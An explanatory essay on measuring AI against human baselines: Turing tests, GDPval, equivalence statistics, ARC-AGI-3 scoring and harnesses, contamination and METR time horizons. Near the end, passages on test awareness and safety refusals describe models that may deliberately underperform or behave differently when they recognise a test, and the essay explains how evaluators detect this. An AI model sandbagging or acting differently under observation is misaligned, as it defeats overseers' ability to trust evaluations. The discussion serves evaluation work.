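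The bet was still open in October 2025. By then, forecasters answering a question Barnett posed on Metaculus in 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass in time. Kurzweil did not claim victory when the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014. He found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The results from Jones and Bergen do not settle the bet, since their longest games lasted an eighth as long as one of the bet's interviews.

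### What a pass in conversation shows

Few judges in a five-minute test ask a candidate to do anything like reconciling a set of accounts, though a judge with two hours could. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned how their partner wrote, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation ran.

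These scores therefore have little to do with problem-solving. GPT-4o is much more capable than ELIZA, but did no better without a persona. GPT-4.5 gained 37 percentage points from a prompt about slang and shyness, which could not have improved its arithmetic. Even without the persona, judges identified GPT-4.5 correctly only 64% of the time, which would satisfy Turing's prediction that by the year 2000 they would be right no more than 70% of the time. Online participants identified ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, correctly 73% of the time, three points above that limit.

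A capable system also has to hide some of its abilities. Jones and Bergen delayed every machine's reply according to the length of the messages, because an instant answer would have given it away. Showing too much knowledge can also reveal a machine. One judge correctly chose the human because "they didn't know something that any AI should know", and verdicts based on a partner's ignorance were among the most accurate. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would.

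Jones and Bergen have a reasonable answer to the charge that the models won by superficial tricks. In a side-by-side test, a machine has to seem more human than half the people it meets, and a few slang words would not be enough. Judges can also follow up on anything suspicious, so memorized answers help less than they do on a benchmark. But this defends the game as a test of humanlikeness, which is how Jones and Bergen are inclined to read it. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a *Science* article arguing that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, although it still influences how people talk about AGI. Johnson reports that even four academics who argue in *Nature* that AGI has arrived count this standard as only the lowest tier of evidence.

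### From conversation to finished work

Asking judges which piece of work is better removes the reason to hide ability. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this for 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. They chose well-paid occupations done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

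For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so there were nine comparisons per model for each task.

In 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Scores have since risen. A table that OpenAI published in April 2026 shows 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to ZDNet Korea's *오픈AI, GPT-5.5 출시…앤트로픽과 정면 비교 승부*. Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

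The headline figure for 2025 counts ties in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If graders called 10% of comparisons ties, for example, it would score 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore further from parity than its 47.6% suggests. The 2026 scores leave more room for ties. If they count ties the same way and as many as 20% of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties, it would still score about 75% with each tie counted as half a win.

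Two related measures are easy to confuse with these scores. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the same 220 tasks but reports Elo ratings, which show how a model performs relative to the others in the pool. The second measure is GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal follow-up with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor. Without the predecessor's score, that gain does not show how either model compares with a professional.

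### Objections to GDPval

Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis criticizes the tasks for supplying nearly everything the worker needs to know, when gathering context is a large part of a real job. On SemiAnalysis's own test, GDPx, models must find the facts in a simulated workplace, and the best model completed only 12% of the work. SemiAnalysis also chose much harder assignments, so the missing context explains only part of that low score.

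Patwardhan and colleagues concede this point and tested it by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length. The shorter requests left out hints such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem, and GPT-5 did worse on them. They also acknowledge that each task is one-shot, so the model cannot ask the client a question or revise a draft after comments. The benchmark also leaves out work that depends on communication between people. Projects whose steps depend on one another need a different kind of test.

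Graders' taste is another concern, because they considered style and layout as well as correctness, and two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, and GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to convert its files into images and check them for faults, its win rate rose by 5 points. The blinding was also imperfect, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. These clues could have influenced graders who disliked or admired AI.

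Some of this taste belongs in the test, since a client can reasonably complain about an unreadable slide deck. It is also normal for experts to disagree when two pieces of work are close in quality. The graders could detect poor work, since GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time. A more serious problem is that a win rate treats all losses alike. The researchers had more experts review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of ratings the expert preferred the model's version. But in about 29% of ratings the expert judged the work bad or worse, including roughly 3% in which the expert judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

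GDPval's graders may also miss errors. They spent an average of 109 minutes on a task when they first graded it, while the work took about 404 minutes, so they could hardly have redone it. This may help explain how models can beat professionals on GDPval but get most of the accounting tasks from Benchek and colleagues partly wrong. The accounting graders had a list of mistakes to look for, whereas GDPval's graders had only the request, the files and the deliverables. Professionals' work may also contain hidden errors, and any that the model makes too don't affect the comparison.

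A good win rate also doesn't mean that an employer can do without supervision. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals. When Patwardhan and colleagues included the time for an expert to review each result and redo the unsatisfactory ones, the process was only 1.12 times faster than having the expert do everything. That estimate used GPT-5's win rate of 39%. A model that won more often would save more time, but the review would still take as long until somebody trusted the model enough to skip it.

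### Why "no significant difference" is not proof of equality

Suppose that 50 judges each try to pick out the machine and 25 succeed. It is tempting to announce that people cannot tell the difference. But the 90% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is

0.5 ± 1.645 × √(0.25 / 50),

or about 38% to 62%. Judges who are right 62% of the time can tell the difference fairly well, and 50 verdicts do not rule that out. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no difference and looks for evidence against it. With few verdicts it will seldom find any, so a careless evaluator is more likely to declare equality than a careful one.

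In Jones and Bergen's experiment, for example, online participants chose GPT-4.5 without its persona as the human in 32 of 76 games, or 42%. This was not significantly below 50%, and Jones and Bergen describe the model as indistinguishable from people in that group. But the 90% interval runs from about 33% to 51%, so the judges' true accuracy could have been as high as 67%. Undergraduates correctly identified the same system as the AI 72% of the time.

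In an equivalence test, the evaluator assumes that there *is* a meaningful difference and needs evidence to reject that assumption. Before the test, the evaluator sets an equivalence margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points, for example, any true judge accuracy between 45% and 55% counts as chance. The system passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy lies inside that range. This is the same as running two tests, one against each end of the range, each with at most a 5% risk of a false pass.

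For a system that really is indistinguishable, the number of verdicts needed is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / margin².

The 0.25 is the variance of a single verdict when judges are right half the time (0.5 × 0.5). The 1.645 allows for the 5% risk at each end. The 1.282 gives the system an 80% chance of passing, because a normally distributed result falls within 1.282 standard errors of its true value 80% of the time. With a margin of 0.05, the formula gives 857 verdicts.

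| Equivalence margin | Verdicts needed | Judges' measured accuracy must fall between |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5,355 | 49.1% and 50.9% |
| 5 points | 857 | 47.8% and 52.2% |
| 10 points | 215 | 45.6% and 54.4% |
| 15 points | 96 | 43.4% and 56.6% |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of verdicts needed, which gives a developer a motive to argue for a wide margin. The margin should instead depend on how the AI will be used. For a customer-service chat, it may not matter if customers can detect the machine 58% of the time, whereas a researcher studying online fraud would care about a smaller difference. If each of the 36 people in the Finnish test gave one verdict, the interval would extend about 14 points either side of the result, which is barely narrow enough for the last margin in the table and too wide for the others.

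GPT-4.5 with its persona fails by this standard. The interval for how often judges took it for the human runs from about 68% to 77%, far above any reasonable margin around 50%. Judges noticed a difference between the model and the people but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so reversing their verdicts would give the right answer 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so a machine might surpass most people at seeming human, as it might at writing poetry. They expect judges' assumptions to change, and a pass that depends on those assumptions may not last.

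For a claim that a system can replace someone, only the lower end matters, since an employer would not object to better work. The evaluator can then run a single test against that end, as in the accounting threshold. In a blind comparison, this lowers the 1.282 in the formula to 0.842 and the number of verdicts required at 5 points to 619. With the two groups of judges combined, both persona-prompted models pass this weaker test with a 5-point margin in both the five-minute and 15-minute games.

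Careless judging pulls scores toward 50%, and a larger sample does not correct this. If half the judges choose at random, a system that attentive judges would prefer only 40% of the time will score 45%. An equivalence test therefore needs a control that attentive judges should recognize, such as ELIZA in the conversations or GPT-4o among the deliverables. If the control also scores near 50%, passing the test is not evidence that the system matches people.

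The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent, which they rarely are. In the imitation game, each judge gave four verdicts. A GDPval score for one model rests on 1,980 comparisons, nine for each of 220 tasks, and graders of the same task will often favour the same side. If verdicts on the same task had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,980 comparisons would be as informative as about 580 independent ones. Adding a tenth comparison to every task would raise that figure only to about 595, while doubling the number of tasks would double it.

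## Choosing the people and the test conditions

A test with thousands of verdicts will still mislead if it compares the system with the wrong people or gives one side help that the other lacks. Evaluators make these choices before they collect any data, and a single choice can change a score by tens of percentage points.

### Which people

Someone testing an AI system on the month-end accounting close could compare it with the general public, educated adults, staff accountants or the best accountant available. The general public is a sensible comparison for tasks that nobody has trained for, such as an unfamiliar puzzle. Educated adults are a better group for testing a claim about general intelligence, and people who do the job are better for testing a claim that a system could replace them.

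The best expert is a suitable comparison for a claim that a system outperforms everyone, but this standard rises as the evaluator tests more people. If skill follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 accountants will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above it. Burnell and colleagues mention the top score in the sample as a possible pass mark, but point out that its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

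Descriptions of the test group can be ambiguous. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the more than 400 people who tried the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as untrained. A blog post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, notes that they are described elsewhere as "STEM Professionals". Both descriptions could be accurate, since an engineer may never have trained on such puzzles. But beating engineers at abstract puzzles is a greater achievement than beating a cross-section of adults.

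### Practice, time, tools and help from AI

*Game2Player* (2026) recruited 15 people through an advertisement for a video-game study, so they probably play more games than average. They played 287 game tasks and succeeded 51.8% of the time, counting only each person's first attempt at a task. They had at most ten minutes per attempt and played in real time, while the AI models paused the game at every step. The researchers therefore treat the human score as a reference for first-time play. A model might beat that score just because it had more time to choose each action.

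Instructions also affect performance. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), researchers asked 64 paid online participants to think aloud while playing games and to put detailed commentary ahead of speed. Their 144 successful playthroughs averaged about 950 actions each. Such recordings are useful for studying how people reason but would be a poor baseline for how efficiently they play.

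In 2026, the evaluator also has to decide whether people may use AI. If the claim is that a system matches unaided human ability, participants have to work without AI and under supervision, because anyone working at home can easily ask a chatbot. If the claim is that a system could replace an accountant, the comparison should be with an accountant using her usual software, which may include a language model. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose unaided accountants succeed on 80% of tasks, accountants with a model on 90%, and the model alone on 79%. The model is well within 10 points of the unaided accountants, but an employer who replaced an accountant already using the model with the model alone would see the success rate fall by 11 points. The accounting threshold set out earlier needs to address this, because it allows web search, and search engines now often return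 answers written by AI.

### DeepMind's procedure

Burnell and colleagues offer the most complete procedure for a claim about general intelligence. They treat eight faculties as building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Problem solving and social cognition combine several of these.

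An evaluator first assembles tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in difficulty and format, and stay private. An outside party should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, a representative sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI system. The evaluator decides separately for each task which tools to allow. For example, a task meant to test memory for historical events tests search instead if the system looks up the answers on the web.

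The evaluator then combines the results into one score per faculty for each person and for the system. If the system outscores 930 of 1,000 people on reasoning and 410 on learning, it is at the 93rd percentile for reasoning and the 41st for learning. Each percentile needs a margin of error to account for flawed tasks, tasks that measure something other than the intended faculty, and variation between the system's attempts.

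According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That understates how evenly capable the system would be compared with most of the sample, since few people are above the median on everything. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 would be. However, the result would be little evidence of how well the system does skilled work such as the month-end close.

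The 99th percentile is less demanding than it sounds for specialist knowledge. In a sample where one adult in a hundred is an accountant, a system could reach the 99th percentile on accounting questions by outscoring only the people who aren't accountants. Neither profile shows how fast the system works, how readily it takes risks or whether it can complete a particular job. Burnell and colleagues want separate tests of all three.

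When the framework came out, nobody could run the whole procedure because of the shortage of good tests described earlier. Burnell and colleagues therefore announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests, including tests of executive functions.

### What evaluators should disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what an AI developer should publish about a test. They wrote the standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but many of its items apply to any comparison with people. For a human baseline, a report should state:

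- who the people were and how the evaluator recruited them
- how they performed, and how their test differed from the AI's
- how the evaluator got them to do their best, for example through pay, time and instructions

A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. For the AI, the report should give the exact model version, any active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions.

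Citing a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues, McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers may claim scores "above human average" without defining the level of expertise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could fully meet it with a bad baseline by describing that baseline openly, though readers would at least be able to see that it was bad.

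### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game without instructions

The ARC benchmarks apply Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills. In the first two versions, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

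ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player learns what they do by running into them. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and nothing moves while the player thinks. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

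The foundation tested members of the public in person in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Participants came for 90 minutes, tried about nine games each, and received $115 to $140 plus $5 for every game they finished. Staff asked players to stop after 20 minutes on a game and cut them off after 30. Each person had one attempt at a game, but could restart the current level. To match the AI's conditions, the foundation told neither the people nor the models that this was an ARC test.

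About ten people tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level, and sent the other games back for revision.

### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions that the AI and people needed. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median person, or the slower of the middle two, as the baseline. If that person needed h actions and the AI needed a, the AI's score for the level is

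S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. *VISTA* (2026) and ARC Prize's published rules use this version of the formula. The formula in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 132%, although the paper's text also gives the limit as 115%.

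Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the game's score is the weighted average. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, or 100%. Suppose a player of a six-level game matches the baseline on the first four levels, needs twice as many actions on the fifth, and never finishes the sixth. The score is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25 + 0) / 21 ≈ 54%.

ARC Prize slightly overstates what a total of 100% means when it says the AI matched or beat the baseline on every level. The 115% cap lets better results on some levels make up for a worse result on another. For example, an AI that used 7% fewer actions than the baseline on the first five levels could use about 26% more on the sixth and still score 100% for the game.

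The baseline was originally the second-best person, and the cap was 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April, about three weeks after the launch. If the second-best person needed 10 actions for a level and the median person needed 15, an AI that took 15 would have scored 44% before the change and 100% after it. ARC Prize had a reasonable motive, since one lucky playthrough could set an unfair standard, and it put the net effect at about half a percentage point. The best models were scoring below 1% at the time, so the change didn't affect whether any of them passed. A similar change would be much harder to defend if a model were close to the pass mark.

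### Why the average person does not score 100%

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people finished each one. This percentage doesn't measure how often a typical person finishes a game. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

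The rule of two in ten also lets fairly hard games through. A game that only one person in five can finish has a 62% chance of passing, and a game that one person in ten can finish has a 26% chance.

The baseline for a late level comes from an even more select group, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. In one game, four of 11 people completed the last level, so the third-fastest of them set the baseline. Someone who exactly matched it did better than eight of the 11. This helps explain the average human tester's score, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates at 48%.

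The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that the foundation set people at 100% by construction, and calls the headline contrast between people and AI "basically p-hacking". The first complaint is right, because the foundation chose games that people could finish and made the successful players its standard, which guaranteed the "100% for humans" result. The p-hacking charge goes too far, since the paper states the rule openly and models that scored below 1% in March would have scored below the average person under almost any rule.

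The pay scheme may also have lowered the human figures. The $5 bonus rewarded finishing a game, so people had no financial reason to save actions, though some restarted levels to play more efficiently anyway. People could also earn more by abandoning a hard game for an easier one. The foundation discarded sessions where people obviously did this, but the median unsuccessful attempt still lasted only 5.9 minutes, far short of the time limit. Some of these people had probably given up on games they could have solved. A larger bonus, partly tied to the number of actions, would have shown how much of the gap was due to effort.

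### Should the model remember what it was thinking?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different results on the 55 semi-private games. The foundation doesn't publish these games, but it has to send them to developers' servers during a test. The table comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
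|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can keep notes in its visible replies, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep that reasoning between moves and to summarize conversations that become too long (compaction).

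The argument for the adapter is that people remember what they have worked out. A player who has learned that a red block opens a door does not have to work it out again before the next move. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games in July, it found that the model was more or less working things out again before each move. The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids would fit, even at one character per cell, while people need about 50 actions for one of the longer levels. With reasoning retained and compaction on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

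OpenAI uses these settings in its ordinary products, and any paying developer can turn them on. They were not built for the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such settings if testers report them and the cost. He rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

Supporters of the standard harness can answer that people forget most of what they think, and that choosing what to remember is part of learning a game. The standard harness tests this because the model must decide what to write down. The adapter may preserve far more detail than a person could, and the people in San Francisco had no scratch pad. ARC Prize also calls the retained reasoning "opaque", so outsiders cannot check what it contains. A fair comparison between companies also requires a shared interface. TNW's *OpenAI's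 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol got that score on the standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person. The standard harness makes the model play like someone who loses her train of thought after every move and has only her notes, and nobody has tested people that way. If testers worry that the adapter gives the model too good a memory, they could let people take notes and see whether the baseline improves. The standard harness is better for ranking models.

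The bottom row of the table complicates OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better records of earlier moves. On the standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, perhaps because it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. These are guesses, and they are hard to check because ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run per setting. For the same reason, the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may be luck.

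The choice of people matters as much as the harness. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, so it beat the median successful player. On the standard harness it fell well short of that player, but its score of 62.7% is still above OpenAI's figure of 48% for the average tester. The comparison with the average tester is shaky because OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, and because the human logs that ARC Prize has published cover only the public games, while Astra played the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's documents also disagree about which set is harder. The paper calls the private games significantly more difficult, but the testing policy says the public ones are.

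Costs also differed. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while a human attempt cost the foundation about $13 before bonuses. An employer would care about that difference, but the score doesn't account for it.

Harnesses built for these particular games are a separate matter. Researchers at Duke University wrote one after studying three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but stayed at 0% on another. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Some of the credit for such results may belong to the engineers, which a tester can check by running the harness on games its designers have never seen.

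### Contamination

Contamination raises the AI's score, and keeping the exact questions private doesn't fully prevent it. A developer can have a model invent thousands of puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful solutions. The model is then compared with people who haven't had any practice on that kind of puzzle.

The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. Its strongest clue came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. Yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material, though this does not show how much that raised its score.

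A tester can check for contamination by writing a similar private test and seeing whether a model's gains carry over. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model nearly quadrupled the previous record on that benchmark. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, it improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and only tied with two other models. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers these results consistent with training on games of this kind. However, his test cannot show what data Anthropic used, and ARC Prize attributes the model's gains to better reasoning.

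ARC Prize also monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private games. Developers can train on the public games, so if semi-private scores rise toward the public ones, the semi-private games may have leaked too. This check works only if the tester knows how large the gap should be, which is another reason to determine which set is harder.

### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation lowers the AI's score, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluator can detect it by changing the settings, instructions and budget one at a time. If the score keeps rising, the model's limit is higher than the test has measured. Reading the records of failed attempts also helps distinguish a model that repeatedly loses track of what it has worked out from one that never works it out.

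If testers try 20 setups on the test questions and report the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. They should choose the setup using practice questions, then run it once on the test questions.

The same bias applies to people, where it favours the AI. Bored or badly paid participants set a low standard for it to beat. An evaluator who spends weeks adjusting the AI's instructions but gives people a one-page form also favours the AI, even if both sides officially have the same tools.

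### Safety refusals

Developers train models to decline some requests, and most marking schemes count a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model refuses 15 of 100 chemistry questions and answers 68 of the others correctly, it scores 68%, but its accuracy on the 85 questions it attempted is 80%. Neither figure is its true ability, because the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest.

The evaluator should count refusals separately from mistakes and, if possible, also test a version of the model without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both versions. If a developer publishes only results with safeguards on, the model can look less dangerous than it would be once somebody finds a way around them. Results without safeguards can also understate a model's ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher, possibly because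 the training that removes refusals damages other skills.

Whether refusals should count as failures depends on the claim. For a safety threshold, they should not, because they hide an ability that the evaluator needs to know about. If the claim is that a system can replace an employee, refusing ordinary work should count as a failure.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a test may perform better or worse than it would in ordinary use. It might check its answers more carefully than it would for a customer, or apply tricks it learned for that benchmark. It might also hold back, for example if its training data includes discussions of how high scores on dangerous skills lead to restrictions. People react to being tested too, but they usually know that a good result is in their interest.

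Gemini's knowledge of the ARC colours shows that a model may recognise a test even when the instructions don't name it. Evaluators can check for this by giving the model matched tasks, half of which look like an exam and half like a normal user request. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, awareness of being tested is a likely cause. Evaluators can also vary what the instructions say about the consequences of a high score. A model that does worse when success would count against it is probably holding back. They can also briefly train a copy of the model on a few correct answers. A sudden jump in its score on quite different questions would suggest that the model already had the ability.

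Evaluators can also search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none proves little, since a model need not write down everything that influences it. The harness can also make this check impossible. With the Provider Adapter, Astra's private reasoning passes from move to move without the testers seeing it, so the run that best reproduces a person's memory is also harder to examine for signs that the model knew it was being tested.

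## Measuring how long a task an AI can complete

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures their ability in human working time. It does so because an employer cannot tell from a score of 62.7% on a set of puzzle games whether a model could handle an hour's work or a month's. A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

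In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit METR's chart of time horizons with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

The hours measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task must be one connected piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. By the same rule, matching 2,000 payments to invoices is a short task, but a month-end close is a long one if an entry misbooked on the first day distorts the final statements.

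### Collecting the tasks and timing the people

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which fall into three groups:

- 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files contains a script
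- 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, which take between a minute and 30 hours
- seven machine-learning research problems from a collection called RE-Bench, each with a fixed length of eight hours

One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to get a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster. Software scores every answer.

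To find out how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them as quickly as possible. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

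A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. One slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary mean. If two people take two hours and eight hours, for example, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary mean is five. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human times and estimated the length themselves.

METR then runs each model on the tasks, about eight times per task in the original study and six times now. It chooses and adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks before starting the test tasks. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark from human results. On the RE-Bench problems, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so roughly half of those people would have failed.

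### From success rates to a time horizon

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the length of the task in human time. For each model, the fit determines h, the 50% horizon, and β, which describes how steeply success falls as tasks grow longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one hour to two multiplies the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty.

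Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours. Suppose that a model with this horizon has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Going from 12 hours down to 70 minutes takes 3.36 halvings, so with logarithms to base 2,

β = 1.386 / 3.36 ≈ 0.412.

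Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. A 40-hour project is 1.74 doublings longer than a 12-hour one, so its odds of success are e^(−0.412 × 1.74), or about 0.49 to 1, which is a 33% chance.

On the same curve, the model would be 99% reliable at tasks of roughly 19 seconds, because reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 11.1 halvings of task length from 12 hours. A model that completes a third of week-long projects would then fail more than one in 100 tasks that take half a minute.

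### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simpler curve, modelled on radioactive decay. It assumes that the model runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time a task contains, and that one failure ruins the task. The 50% horizon is then a half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h).

With the same horizon of 12 hours, the model succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks, 25% of 24-hour tasks and 10% of 40-hour tasks. The table compares this curve with two versions of METR's. In the second, the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, because Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

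| | METR's curve, 80% horizon of 70 minutes | METR's curve, 80% horizon of 2 h 24 min | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 19 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 70 minutes | 2 h 24 min | 3 h 52 min |
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Success on a 40-hour project | 33% | 26% | 10% |
| Success on a 167-hour project (a working month) | 17% | 9% | under 0.01% |

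All three columns describe a model with a "12-hour time horizon", but they imply very different results for a month-long project. Anyone who uses the 12-hour figure to judge performance on long projects is also assuming a particular shape for the curve.

The evidence from shorter tasks favors METR's curve. Under a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but the measured fraction is smaller. One reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if the risk of failure were constant within each task, the average success rate across easy and hard tasks would fall more slowly as tasks got longer, because the long tasks a model still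 completes are the ones that suit it.

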